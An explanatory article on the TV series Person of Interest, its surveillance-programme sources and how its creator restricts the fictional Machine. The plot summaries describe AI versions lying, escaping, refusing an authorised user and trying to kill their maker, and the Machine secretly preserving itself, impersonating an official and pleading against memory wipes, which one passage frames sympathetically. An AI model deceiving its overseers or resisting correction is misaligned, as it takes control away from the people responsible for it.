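# Secret benevolent surveillance AI in television and film: Person of Interest and related works

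## What is a hidden guardian AI, and what happens in Person of Interest?

*Person of Interest* is an American television drama that CBS broadcast from 2011 to 2016. In it, a secret computer system watches everyone through street cameras, telephone calls, emails and electronic payments, and works out who is about to be the victim or culprit in a violent crime. The US government uses the system to catch terrorists. The man who built it and a few helpers use the warnings the government throws away to save strangers, who seldom learn how. A voice-over addresses the viewer as one of these strangers. It begins "You are being watched", according to El Litoral's *Person of Interest*, and ends "victim or perpetrator, if your number's up... we'll find *you*", according to the film database IMDb.

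A surveillance AI is an AI system that gathers and interprets data about people on a mass scale, whatever anyone does with the results. A hidden guardian is an agent that protects people who do not know it exists and leaves them to choose their own aims. A hidden ruler is an agent that secretly decides how people should live and steers them there. An agent here can be a program, a person or a group. In *Person of Interest*, the guardian is a partnership between a computer that gives warnings and some people who act on them.

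Secrecy makes a guardian AI hard to tell apart from a ruler. A guardian might arrange for a stranger to spill coffee on a man so that he goes home to change and misses the gunman waiting at his office. A ruler might use the same trick to make a man miss a job interview, because it has decided that he would be more useful in a different trade. Both men see only an accident, so neither knows there is anyone to ask for a reason. A falling murder rate would not show which kind of AI was responsible, since a ruler may also want fewer murders, and an AI that nobody knows about can hide its failures. To judge it, somebody has to find out what its goals are and who, if anyone, can stop it.

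Viewers of the series get an inside view of the Machine that the characters mostly lack. Many scenes cut to its camera feeds, where a white square around a passer-by's head marks someone of no interest and a yellow one seems to mark someone who knows the Machine exists.

Jonathan Nolan, who worked on the *Dark Knight* films with his brother Christopher, created the series, his first for television. It ran for five seasons and 103 episodes. The first episode drew 13.33 million viewers, according to *Pilot*, an entry in the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki. ComicBook.com's *CBS’ Cancelled Sci-Fi Show Was a 5-Part Masterpiece* puts the weekly audience at 12 to 14 million in the first two seasons and 6 to 7 million in the last. Fisher (2026), in *Person Of Interest*, attributes the cancellation to CBS earning too little from a show that Warner Bros. owned.

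The series also changed its subject over time. Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television*, published the week of the finale, describes a vigilante show with a clever premise that had become science fiction by the end. While the Machine only supplies clues, viewers have little reason to wonder whether it protects people or governs them. That question becomes pressing once viewers can compare the Machine with a second AI.

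Other works explore the same question. In *Travelers* (2016–2018), a future AI called the Director sends human minds into the past to change history. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), *Eagle Eye* (2008) and the third season of Nolan's later series *Westworld* (2020), powerful computers interfere with people in the name of safety or order. In *Minority Report* (2002), police arrest people for murders that psychics have foreseen.

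### The story in order

In *Person of Interest*, the US government gives itself the power to read every email and listen to every call after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it has no way to sort through what it collects. Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, builds a system to do this with Nathan Ingram, his business partner and closest friend, who deals with the officials. They call it the Machine. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine* reconstructs a timeline in which Finch first tests the system in January 2002, it goes into service in February 2005, and the partners' company sells it to the government for one dollar and ships it out in 2009.

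The Machine turns out to detect every sort of planned violence, so Finch teaches it to sort threats into two classes. Relevant threats are those to national security. Irrelevant ones are ordinary violent crimes, such as a husband planning to kill his wife or a gang about to silence a witness. For both classes, the Machine outputs a "number", the Social Security number of someone involved in the coming violence, without indicating whether that person is the victim or the perpetrator. It inserts relevant numbers into FBI and NSA reports without revealing their source, and most officials who read them assume they are ordinary intelligence. It erases irrelevant numbers every night at midnight.

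Ingram cannot bear the erasure. Before the handover, he secretly adds a back door that lets him receive the irrelevant numbers. Finch discovers it in September 2010, argues that they should not play God, and shuts it off. Within two weeks, a bombing arranged by officials to protect the secret kills Ingram and injures Finch. When Finch reopens the back door the following night, he finds that the Machine had classed Ingram as irrelevant. In the first episode, however, Finch says he built the back door himself. The Person of Interest Wiki lists this as a continuity error, but says that Finch is so private that he might simply be avoiding any mention of Ingram.

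From then on Finch receives the irrelevant numbers himself. A payphone rings and a voice reads out coded book titles and authors' initials. The library shelf numbers of those books combine to form the nine digits. Finch can identify the person but cannot fight, so in 2011 he hires John Reese, a former Special Forces soldier and CIA officer who is presumed dead. Two New York detectives gradually join them. Joss Carter first hunts Reese for his vigilante violence, then becomes an ally. A member of a ring of corrupt police kills her in the third season. Lionel Fusco is corrupt when Reese blackmails him into helping, but he slowly becomes honest.

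The second season reveals that the Machine has a mind of its own, or something close to one. Finch designed it to wipe its memory each night. To get round this, it has invented a businessman named Ernest Thornhill and made him head of a company whose employees type its encrypted memories back in. After a hostile virus forces it to restart, it leaves the government site where it was housed and spreads itself through the national electricity grid over five weeks, having impersonated an official to confirm the order for the move. The Person of Interest Wiki still lists the extent of its self-awareness as unknown, but the plot clearly shows it forming a long-term plan, hiding the plan from Finch, and carrying it out to preserve itself.

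Root and Sameen Shaw join the story at about this time. Root is a hacker and contract killer who regards the Machine as something near to a god. It makes her its analog interface, the human through whom an AI speaks and acts. Shaw is a government assassin who has spent her career dealing with relevant numbers without knowing where they came from. She changes sides after her employers try to kill her.

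In the third season, John Greer, a former British intelligence officer who runs a private spying firm called Decima Technologies, obtains and activates a second AI, Samaritan. The NSA had begun it as a rival project, but Congress ended the work when the Machine was ready first. Meanwhile, a violent privacy group leaks the existence of the government's programme, officials cut their link with the Machine, and Samaritan takes its place. Finch built the Machine as a closed system that takes no questions and gives out only numbers, whereas Samaritan is an open system that its users can question and direct. Samaritan has none of the restrictions Finch placed on the Machine, and it soon sets out to reshape society.

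Finch and the others spend the fourth season hiding under false identities, still working through their numbers, while Samaritan searches for them and for the Machine. Samaritan eventually floods the power grid and corners the Machine in a single New York substation. Finch and Root save only the core of the program, compressed into a device the size of a briefcase. In the fifth season, they rebuild it on a cluster of 300 PlayStation 3 consoles, this time as an open system that the team can question. Finch later closes it again.

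A Samaritan agent kills Root, and the Machine adopts her voice. After her death, Finch becomes willing to break his own rules in the fight. He steals ICE-9, a computer virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine. Greer sacrifices his life trying to stop him, but fails. Finch releases the virus, but Samaritan has kept a backup on an isolated server in a Federal Reserve bank, and a compressed version of it escapes to a satellite. Someone must send a copy of the Machine after it from a rooftop antenna, knowing that Samaritan will respond with a missile. Finch plans to go, but Reese, with the Machine's help, tricks him into going to the wrong roof. Reese sends the copy from the right one and dies there.

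The copy of the Machine destroys the copy of Samaritan, while the virus finishes off both originals. A week later the surviving copy downloads itself into the team's abandoned base. Shaw answers a payphone that rings as she walks past, and the Machine begins to sort the pedestrians around her as it did in the first episode.

### One number, from warning to rescue

The first episode shows how little information the team has. Finch's new number belongs to Diane Hansen, an assistant district attorney with the best conviction record in her department. Finch tells Reese that something bad will happen to her or because of her, perhaps in a week or in five minutes. In the transcript on Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot* page, he says his information is "incomplete, but it's never wrong".

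Reese has to find out the rest. He breaks into Hansen's apartment and copies the files on her laptop. While standing behind her in a security queue, he takes control of her phone, which lets him track her location and listen through it even when she is not on a call. He also hides a wireless camera in her home. As a prosecutor, Hansen has hundreds of possible enemies, and Reese narrows them to two. One is Wheeler, a colleague she used to date; Reese reasons that 40% of murders involve some kind of romance. The other is Lawrence Pope, whom she is prosecuting for killing five people over drug money.

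Fusco, giving evidence against Pope, lets slip a detail that could clear him. Hansen visits Pope in jail and promises to find the real killers. Pope warns her that the killers have powerful protectors and will kill him, his younger brother Michael and probably her. From what they overhear, Reese and Finch conclude that Hansen is an honest prosecutor in danger. Reese goes looking for Michael, the one witness, and rescues him from a car in which a man named Stills is about to shoot him. Stills is a narcotics detective whose crew robs drug dealers, kills the witnesses and relies on Fusco to frame someone else. That night somebody stabs Pope to death in his cell, and Hansen looks like the next victim.

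The next day a caller summons Hansen to a back street in Brooklyn. Reese follows with a machine gun and takes aim as Stills and his men walk up behind her. Hansen turns round and complains that they have kept her waiting. She runs the crew and had Pope killed, and she had questioned him in jail to learn what he knew. She now orders Stills to murder Wheeler, who has begun to suspect her, that evening.

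Fusco catches Reese listening and drives him out to Oyster Bay to kill him. Reese escapes by setting off a grenade in the car and reaches Wheeler's building, where Stills is waiting in the darkened lobby with a former convict who is to take the blame. Wheeler comes out of the lift with his young son. The boy drops his ball, picks it up from beside Reese's foot, and leaves with his father, neither of them noticing anything wrong. Reese then shoots Stills dead. In court the next morning, a recording that was supposed to be an emergency call turns out to be Hansen ordering the murder. Wheeler, who is in the courtroom, learns that someone meant to kill him but not who prevented it.

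Finch's claim about his information barely holds up, because Hansen was about to be part of a murder. But almost everything the two men inferred from her number was wrong until the last few hours. If Reese had fired when he first took aim, he would have been defending the person giving the orders. The man who needed protecting had been on his list of suspects. The Citizen's *What to watch* describes this uncertainty as routine in the early series, with almost no context and never any assurance about who will pull the trigger.

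Some viewers found it dull that the Machine gives only a nine-digit number as a clue. A review on the Rifters blog, also titled *Person of Interest*, called the early Machine a "fortune-cookie dispenser" whose job any human informant could have done. This is a fair complaint about the drama of the first weeks, but it overlooks that such a limited clue makes Reese and Finch responsible for every later judgement, including the mistaken ones.

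The Machine could apparently have told them more. A later episode shows it assessing whether a man is a victim or a perpetrator. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the marks of a perpetrator include motivation and capability, and those of a victim include how easy he is to locate and how well he can defend himself. Finch has chosen to withhold all of this from the Machine's users. His choice limits what they can do with it, but it also leaves them to find out the rest by their own methods, which in Hansen's case meant burglary, a hijacked phone and a camera in her home. No court approved any of this, and they would have put the same camera in her home if she had been the victim.

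## Which real surveillance programmes lie behind the series?

The Machine's closest real predecessor is Total Information Awareness (TIA), a research programme that the US Defense Department started after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to find terrorists through the electronic records they leave. Jonathan Nolan says in Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* that he based much of the Machine's mechanism on TIA. But he had been thinking since boyhood about cameras that nobody watches.

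Nolan grew up in Britain in the 1970s. In World Screen's *Exclusive Interview*, he recalls that the police and MI5, the domestic security service, were backing cameras everywhere because of IRA bombings. As a small child he realised there were more cameras than people to watch them, and he wondered what stories they were capturing that nobody saw. Anyone watching would be looking for terrorists and might ignore a kidnapping, which is more or less how the government in the series treats irrelevant numbers. When he moved to the United States in the late 1980s, he found no such network, but cameras began to appear there too after 2001. He told TIME, in *The Real Government Data-Mining Program Behind the Machine on Person of Interest*, that only automation could get through so much footage.

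Nolan connects the British cameras with the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could see the watchtower but never know whether a guard was inside, and would behave as if one always were. In NPR's *Abrams And Nolan Nab A 'Person Of Interest'* (2011), he says that the British authorities put cameras in prominent places as a deterrent. The Machine watches New Yorkers constantly but lacks this deterrent effect, because almost nobody knows about it.

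Nolan had already used the idea in *The Dark Knight* (2008), where Batman turns a city's mobile phones into a tracking system to find the Joker. He told Smithsonian magazine that the film only began to explore a question that interested him, which was how responsible someone would feel for such a system after building it for a single good purpose. He could explore that question further through Finch over the five seasons of *Person of Interest*.

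### Total Information Awareness

The writers repeatedly consulted Shane Harris, a journalist whose book *The Watchers* traces the growth of American surveillance from the 1980s. They also spoke to former NSA and CIA employees. The central figure in Harris's book is John Poindexter, an admiral who worked on national security in Ronald Reagan's White House. Harris told WNYC Studios that Poindexter's quest began with the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Several agencies had clues about the attack, but nobody had put them together. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, then forced Poindexter out of government.

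Poindexter returned after September 11 with the plan for TIA. The nineteen hijackers had rented cars and hotel rooms, bought plane tickets and transferred money, leaving records in private companies' databases. Poindexter wanted to combine those records with what the government already knew. When Harris asked how much of the data he wanted, Poindexter answered "all of it".

Poindexter also proposed a safeguard, which Harris thinks people have overlooked. Software would remove or encrypt names, so that an analyst would see patterns of activity without knowing whose they were. To unlock a name, the analyst would have to show that the pattern matched a known pattern of terrorist activity and get a judge's order. The New Yorker's *'Person of Interest': The TV Show That Predicted Edward Snowden* (2014) traces the Machine's numbers to this part of Harris's book, where analysts see people only as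 numerical codes.

The writers nearly reversed Poindexter's idea. His analyst would have seen the evidence without the name, whereas Finch gets no evidence but can find the name by looking up a Social Security number, without needing a judge. The number therefore protects the identified person's privacy much less than the code would have, although it does stop the Machine's users from browsing through everyone else's lives.

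Congress withdrew TIA's public funding in late 2003. According to Harris, the NSA then broke the programme into parts, classified them and continued the work, dropping only the research into protecting privacy. The producers' accounts of this history are slightly inaccurate. Nolan told NPR that Poindexter himself had moved the programme to the NSA, and Greg Plageman, who ran the series with Nolan, told World Screen that Congress closed it in 2005, the year Congress stops funding Samaritan in the series.

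### Trailblazer and Stellar Wind

In "No Good Deed", a first-season episode from May 2012, NSA analyst Henry Peck mentions TIA and two other real programmes, Trailblazer and Stellar Wind. TV Tropes' *No Good Deed* describes all three as attempts to build a data-mining system similar to the Machine. The Person of Interest Wiki lists them as the failed projects that came before the government commissioned Finch's system.

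The NSA conceived Trailblazer around the turn of the century to pick useful intelligence out of the growing volume of emails, mobile calls and other digital traffic. The programme fell years behind schedule and went hundreds of millions of dollars over budget, and the agency abandoned it in 2006.

Stellar Wind mainly collected data, and it worked well enough to continue. President George W. Bush authorised it in October 2001. The NSA intercepted international calls and emails without warrants when it suspected a link to terrorism, and gathered bulk records of who was contacting whom. The *New York Times* revealed part of this in December 2005. By early 2007 the administration had moved the programme's parts under the authority of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, and much of the collection continued.

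The series' chronology also makes it hard to believe that the government turned to Finch because Stellar Wind and TIA had failed. He first tests the Machine in January 2002, when Stellar Wind was three months old and TIA had barely begun.

### What was real in 2011, and what was not

Nolan liked to say that reality was "one firmware upgrade away" from the series, which was a fair description of many of its individual parts. J.J. Abrams, an executive producer, told NPR that CBS had once opened a meeting with a video of Nolan parking and walking into the building. Someone had put it together as a joke in about twenty minutes, using footage from a dozen existing cameras. Credit card companies were using algorithms to learn customers' habits and flag unusual purchases. A school district had secretly switched on the cameras in pupils' laptops while they were at home.

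Nolan had less support for his claim about Reese's trick of listening through a phone that is not in use. He told NPR that the government had compelled manufacturers to make this possible in phones built since 2005. US law did require telephone companies to make calls tappable, but that is very different from requiring every handset to work as a listening device. Such eavesdropping was possible on some phones, though Nolan admitted that updating a phone's software made it harder.

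Even the irrelevant list had a rough counterpart at the NSA. In June 2013 a radio interviewer asked Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the agency, what happened when it stumbled on something suspicious about an American. The blog post *The NSA and the "Machine"* (2013) reports that he said an analyst discarded it unless it had foreign intelligence value or revealed a truly imminent threat to life or property. The government in the series makes no exception for such threats, so Finch tries to prevent them himself.

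No agency had a system that could make sense of all this material together. When *The Watchers* came out, Harris said that analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center had access to 28 separate data networks and often had to search them one at a time. The master list of known or suspected terrorists had more than half a million names, and he thought most of them were false leads. The series invented an AI that could read all the data, work out what people intended and never name the wrong person. In 2013 Nolan said that a machine would have to be at least as smart as a human being to deduce a person's motives, and that such a machine was still a long way off.

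According to Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include A.I.*, network executives wanted to avoid mentioning where the numbers came from. In the interview, Nolan says only that "someone asked us" very early on whether the series ever had to explain the numbers or reveal that there was a machine. Plageman insisted that viewers had to understand that the show was about AI. The producers got their way, since Finch explains the Machine to Reese in the first episode, but it is less clear how hard they had to fight.

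The producers of *Person of Interest* did not advertise the AI much at first. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is* recalls that when the series began, they would not describe the Machine as a character, only as a more advanced form of the surveillance tools the government already had. A network could sell that premise as a crime drama.

### Snowden and the third season

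On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls every day, including calls within the United States. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what was said. The next day, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained the emails, chats and files of foreign targets from companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The source, an NSA contractor named Edward Snowden, identified himself on June 9.

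Snowden's documents later exposed other programmes. Bullrun was an effort to defeat encryption, and Fairview tapped communications with the help of an American telecoms company. XKEYSCORE let analysts search people's emails and browsing. In his memoir *Permanent Record*, quoted in The New York Review of Books (2019), Snowden calls it "the most invasive" of the NSA's tools because it brought the analyst closest to the person under surveillance. Analysts could use it to look up a particular person, so in the series' terms it is an open system, unlike Finch's original Machine.

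Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that he reacted to the news "with a mixture of jubilation and horror". Plageman joked to TIME that they were printing "Toldja!" T-shirts. Amanda Segel, one of the writers, told The New Yorker that the staff had read the *Guardian* article before coming to work and realised that their episode about Peck mirrored it. Before 2013, Nolan could get a laugh in pitch meetings by pointing to his phone and saying that the NSA might be listening.

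The third season, which began that September, incorporated the disclosures. In "Lethe", broadcast in December, the Machine's internal display briefly lists several real intelligence programmes. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: Lethe* (2025), the display labels PRISM, Bullrun and Fairview "active decoys" for Northern Lights, the government's code name for the Machine project. The writers could thus accept everything Snowden had revealed and still keep the Machine secret within the story.

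The writers also invented the resistance they had expected to see in real life. In June 2013 Plageman told TIME that organised resistance to surveillance would be interesting. The new season introduced Vigilance, the violent privacy group behind the leak about the Machine. Plageman said the group had no real counterpart, though the writers had discussed the hacker collective Anonymous. When Vigilance publishes its stolen documents, reporters ask a senator a few half-hearted questions, which he brushes aside. In the season finale, the group kidnaps several officials, along with Finch and Greer, and broadcasts a mock trial over Northern Lights.

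The season then moved further into science fiction, giving Greer his own AI and exploring the Machine's mind. The Paley Center's *Person of Interest* quotes Nolan as explaining that "now that reality has caught up to us" the show would push further in that direction. The leaks gave the writers a good reason to make this change sooner, but they were probably only part of the reason for it. The second season had ended in May 2013, a month before the leaks, with the Machine already free of government control. A rival AI was a natural next step, and Nolan named the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* as an inspiration for it.

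### Did the series predict the disclosures?

People soon credited the show with foresight, though a simpler explanation is that its writers had read Harris's book. Truthdig's *This TV Show Predicted NSA Surveillance Right Down to the Edward Snowden Whistle-Blower* joked that the show's writers had either remarkable powers of prediction or a surveillance operation of their own.

Most of the general picture was already public when the series began in September 2011. Newspapers had covered the fight over TIA in 2002 and 2003 and warrantless wiretapping in 2005. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans. William Binney, a former NSA official, had been warning of mass surveillance for years before Snowden. Two months after the premiere, Nolan talked about TIA and the NSA on NPR.

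He later told Smithsonian magazine that for careful newspaper readers the disclosures "weren't revelations at all", which goes too far. Nobody could have learned from a newspaper in 2011 that a court had secretly approved the collection of domestic call records on this scale, or which companies were supplying data through PRISM. None of these details appeared in the first two seasons. Snowden also provided the government's own documents, which were much harder to deny than a former employee's word.

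Henry Peck is the best evidence for the claim. He is a young, idealistic NSA analyst who discovers illegal mass surveillance and arranges to meet a journalist, in an episode that aired thirteen months before Snowden's name became public. But TV Tropes identifies the plot as a reworking of *Three Days of the Condor*, a 1975 film about a CIA researcher on the run from killers within his own agency. The ending also differs from Snowden's story. Finch meets Peck in place of the reporter, confirms that the Machine exists, and persuades him to disappear with a new identity, so the public learns nothing.

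The producers admitted that they had guessed wrong on at least two matters. Nolan told TIME that the writers had not originally considered how cheap data storage was becoming, which would let a government keep everything indefinitely. The Machine erases its irrelevant numbers every night, but Nolan now worried about what some future president might do with his emails from 2013. The writers had also expected a massive outcry if people found out about the Machine, but a Pew poll taken days after the first stories suggested that more than half of Americans were not much bothered by PRISM. Nolan told BuddyTV that the outcry might turn out to be "the only science fiction aspect of the show".

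## How does Finch restrict the Machine, and why?

Like the writers, Finch worries about what a government might do with the Machine, but he also fears the Machine itself, because earlier versions lied to him and tried to kill him. He therefore lets it give out only a number, and its users cannot question it. Nobody can change its code remotely. Every midnight it erases its list of ordinary violent crimes and, separately, its own memory. Finch forbids it to give him special protection. He also teaches it how to value people, so that it can use those values to decide what to do when no rule fits.

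### The versions before the Machine

"Prophets", a fourth-season episode from October 2014, flashes back to late 2001, when Finch was testing early versions of the Machine. On October 13 he gives one version a problem in which a couple's car has broken down in the desert and the wife has a broken leg. Not Just Another TV Site's *Person Of Interest: How Do You Teach A Machine To Care?* gives their chance of survival as 31% if the husband carries her and 40% if he leaves her. The program answers that he should leave her.

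If 31% is the chance that both survive together, and the wife dies if he leaves her, then carrying her saves 0.62 lives on average and leaving her saves 0.40. On those assumptions, the program picked the option with the higher percentage and ignored the wife. Its answer prompts Finch to look at its code, where he finds lines he did not write. The program claims that he added them. Not Just Another TV Site attributes the program's deletion to the callous answer, while Person of Interest Wiki's *Flashbacks (Season 4)* attributes it to the lie.

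On November 29, another version refuses to let Nathan Ingram log in, although he has authority over it, and tries to escape through his laptop. It ignores Finch's commands, so he pulls the plug. On December 31, a third version, which Finch has refused to let out, overheats a server to start a fire. The room's fire-suppression system releases halon, a gas that would suffocate Finch. He puts out the fire and smashes the computer with a hammer. On the program's display, the square around his head turns from yellow to red, the colour for a threat.

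Finch tells Ingram that they have taught the program to think and must now get it to care. The next day, January 1, 2002, he starts the version that becomes the Machine. He asks it who he is, and it identifies him as its admin.

Sources give the number of versions as either 43, the total, or 42, the number that failed. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5* quotes Finch asking Root how many of 43 versions did not try to trick or kill him, then answering "One" himself.

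Finch explains that people are born with friendliness, while "A.I. are only born with objectives". TV Tropes compares this with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything else to make more. The version that starts the fire does so because it is trying to get out and Finch is in the way; it need not hate him. The earlier lie also means he cannot find out whether a version is safe by asking it.

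This may be why he restricts even the version that learned to care. He tells Root that he could control it only by crippling it, leaving it "bereft of voice or memory".

### What the Machine may tell people

Finch lets the Machine report only a number. This keeps its users from learning everyone else's secrets and stops the Machine from choosing the response. Crooks and Liars' *A Machine's Gotta Have A Code* (2015) points out that the Machine is supposed to identify threats and leave people to act on them, because people can decide not to kill.

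Because the Machine gives only a number, its users can badly misread it, as Reese did with Diane Hansen's. Government agents make a similar mistake in the third-season episode "4C". According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine sends them Owen Matthews's number because an assassin means to crash a plane to kill him. The nine digits don't show whether Matthews is a target or a threat, and the agents assume the Machine is warning them about something they already fear, that he could embarrass the country by testifying.

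Users cannot ask the Machine to clear up such a mistake, because Finch built it not to accept questions. "The Contingency", which opens the second season, shows how strict he was about this. Root has kidnapped Finch, and Reese asks the Machine for help. It gives him the number of Leon Tao, a stranger who has never heard of Finch or Root. According to SpoilerTV's review, Finch had planned for his own disappearance, but only so that someone else would take over the work. Reese objects: "I won't do this without him."

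Reese has a good reason for asking where one man is, but a government hunting a journalist would want to ask the same sort of question. If the Machine answered such questions, it would have to judge who deserved a reply. Finch avoids giving it that judgement by closing it to everyone, which leaves his friends without its help when they need it. In practice the rule has exceptions, and according to the Person of Interest Wiki, Finch or one of his helpers can sometimes speak into a camera and receive a reply by telephone.

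### Code that nobody can reach

Finch also designs the Machine so that no one can change its code without physical access to the hardware. He thinks a hacker would eventually exploit any remote access he kept for himself. The restriction also stops officials from quietly changing what the Machine looks for without visiting the site where it runs.

Finch is handing over a system that he will not be able to correct if either the government or the Machine goes wrong. Ingram sees this disadvantage in "No Good Deed" and asks whether Finch has a plan in case the government misuses the Machine. Finch replies that they must trust the Machine, and that a back door could compromise it.

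Finch leaves one exception, which he explains in "God Mode", the second-season finale. The Machine will accept changes when somebody attacks it. Finch expected an attack sooner or later, so he released a virus for the attackers to build on and hid his changes inside it. If a crash is severe enough to force a restart, the Machine rings a payphone and gives whoever answers full access for 24 hours. This is an odd risk for Finch to take, because he thought a back door too dangerous. He later apologises to Reese because spreading the virus helped bring about the death of Jessica, the woman Reese loved.

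The series is not entirely consistent about remote access. In September 2010, fourteen months after the Machine was shipped out, Finch changes its settings from a computer in a library. Presumably he uses the back door that Ingram had added by then. If so, Finch was the first person to alter the Machine through such a door, which he had correctly believed was possible.

### The irrelevant list and the quarrel with Ingram

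Finch programs two erasures to happen at midnight, one of the irrelevant numbers and one of the Machine's memories, and summaries often merge them. Deleting the numbers removes the only warning of violence against the people they identify, while deleting the memories limits what the Machine can become. The erasures are easy to confuse because the memory wipe spares only the core code and the relevant numbers, so it would clear the irrelevant list anyway. The Person of Interest Wiki dates both decisions to 2006 and cites the episode "B.S.O.D." for each, but that episode's flashbacks are about the Machine's memory.

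Finch defends erasing the list by pointing to the Machine's purpose. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: The Contingency* (2024) describes a scene set in June 2002 in which he reminds Ingram that they built it specifically to spot terrorists. He also argues that there are too many deaths to prevent, saying "We can't save all of them," as quoted by TV Tropes. Erasing the list also prevents officials from building a permanent file on citizens who might commit a crime, though Finch does not base his argument on that.

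Ingram makes his objection in "No Good Deed", the day before the handover. When Finch mentions the lives the Machine has saved, Ingram replies that it has saved only the relevant ones. He says that everyone is relevant to someone, and that Finch would know this if he had someone in his own life.

Ingram then meets Alicia Corwin, one of the officials responsible for the project, and lets slip that eight people know about the Machine. Corwin is shocked and says there are seven. The eighth is presumably Finch, whose involvement the partners have kept secret. Her reaction frightens Ingram, and he asks Finch about a safeguard against government misuse. After Finch refuses to add a back door, Ingram restarts the Machine alone at night and installs a program called Contingency. He acts out of fear of misuse, but he uses the program to receive the irrelevant numbers.

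By September 2010 Ingram is working on those numbers from an abandoned library. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: Zero Day* (2024) recounts how Finch follows him there and finds a board covered with photographs. Ingram, a software executive with no evident training for this, has saved five people and lost seven. He asks whether Finch could look the next person in the eye and call them irrelevant. Finch insists that a greater good is involved. Finch tries to delete the Contingency and cannot, so he suspends it and removes Ingram's authority over the Machine. He leaves without seeing that the next number on the screen is Ingram's.

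Ingram decides to tell a reporter about the Machine. Finch warns him that people who helped install it have been disappearing, including Lawrence Szilard, who ran the project to reassemble it. Ingram still arranges to meet the reporter at a ferry terminal on September 26.

MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: God Mode* (2024) recounts that a government assassin named Hersh has captured a man who was planning a suicide bombing with a van full of explosives. Hersh drives him to the dock, ties his hands to the steering wheel and leaves the bomb in the back. It explodes as Ingram walks towards Finch. At an emergency medical centre, the injured Finch sees doctors fail to revive his friend Ingram while two government men report that the problem has gone away. Finch's fiancée, Grace, comes looking for him, but he hides from her because she will be in danger if the men learn that he survived.

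Back at the library, Finch asks the Machine whether it knew. Ingram would probably have received a warning about himself if Finch had not suspended the back door thirteen days earlier.

The Machine classed Ingram, the victim of a ferry bombing, as irrelevant, although its main job was to prevent such attacks. The government already knew about this one. The sorting works only if the officials who receive a terrorism warning want to prevent the attack, and here they were using the attack to commit a murder. A second group with no stake in the government's secret might have acted on Ingram's number.

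Ingram's death changes Finch's mind about ordinary victims, but he keeps the nightly deletion when he reopens the back door. Until the team rebuilds the Machine in 2015, it still erases the list each night, but somebody now receives the numbers before they are erased.

### The Machine's own memory

In "Zero Day", Finch reveals that the Machine restarts 1.618 seconds after each nightly memory wipe. The number is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, rounded to three decimal places. It seems to be there for its associations with nature and art, since it has no stated technical purpose in the story.

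Finch explains that the Machine had become attached to him as a child does to a parent. It altered its own code to take care of him, though he had not asked for this loyalty. "But the world didn't need a person to protect it," he says. "It needed a machine." A program that rewrites itself out of affection might later do so for a worse reason, and if it kept its memories, each change could build on the last. The nightly wipe limits it to a single day of memories.

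Flashbacks in "B.S.O.D.", the first episode of the fifth season, show Finch deciding in 2006 to delete the Machine's memories. The Machine has just reminded him that it is the 25th anniversary of his father's death. He tells Ingram that letting it develop beyond its code is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford". Ingram thinks the plan is cruel, because memories make us who we are. The Machine discovers what Finch is writing and pleads with him to stop, but he goes ahead. At midnight it falls silent. He begs it to say something, and it says hello and asks whether he is its admin.

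When Root learns about the wipe, she tells Finch, "You killed it every night." Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* agrees with her because the Machine is clearly alive and wants to survive. The Machine had asked to keep its memories. Arguing that nothing has died, because the same program restarts with the same abilities less than two seconds later, ignores that request.

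The wipe probably also makes the Machine worse at protecting people. It can look up a stranger's records again the next morning, but it loses its conclusions about them and its knowledge of whether its last warning helped. Finch accepted these losses four years after he had started the one version that learned to care. By then he had plenty of evidence that it was kind to him, but he treated that kindness as a warning sign.

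### No special protection for Finch

The Machine first shows this attachment in the flashbacks of "The Contingency", when, without being asked, it saves Finch from being hit by a car. According to Gizmodo, the Machine also arranged for him to meet Grace. Finch then sets limits on such help, although the Person of Interest Wiki says their extent is unclear.

A protector that always put its maker first might neglect a stranger in greater danger. Its enemies could also easily control it by threatening Finch. Root coerces Finch in the same way in "Zero Day", when she threatens to kill Grace unless he cooperates.

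The rule works against Finch when Root kidnaps him and the Machine sends Reese to help Leon Tao instead. Finch seems to have accepted that somebody might have to replace him. In "God Mode" he tells Reese that he left him out of the plan to free the Machine so that Reese could continue their work if Finch was killed.

### The chess lessons

Finch had already taught the Machine the principle behind this rule. "If-Then-Else", a fourth-season episode written by Denise Thé that aired in January 2015, shows him giving it three chess lessons in a New York park in 2003. He moves the pieces while the Machine sends its moves to his phone. When a passer-by offers him a game, he says he is playing with a friend who is a little shy.

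The first lesson is about deciding without knowing everything. In the transcript *Harold imparts advice to an Artificial Intelligence in its infancy*, Finch says there are 72,084 possible chess games by the second move and 9 million by the third. The Machine supplies the figure for the fourth, 318 billion. Finch tells it that nobody can predict them all, so the first move can be terrifying. But a player who makes a mistake has a nearly infinite number of ways to fix it, so the Machine should relax and play. The Machine moves the pawn in front of its king's bishop forward one square, a weak opening that exposes its king.

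In the second lesson, Finch notices that the Machine relies heavily on its queen. He explains that the queen was once the least powerful piece, and that the more powerful a piece is, the more useful it can be as a sacrifice. This is good chess advice, but it is alarming to teach it to a system that will later direct people in gunfights.

Finch addresses this danger in the third lesson. By the end of the afternoon, the Machine plays like a grandmaster, but Finch declines another game. He says that chess comes from a brutal age, when everyone believed that some people were worth more than others. "Real people aren't pieces," he tells the Machine, and it cannot value some of them above others, even for his sake. He says that anyone who sees the world as a game of chess deserves to lose. He adds that he does not envy the Machine the decisions it will have to make, and that one day he will be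 gone and it will have nobody to talk to.

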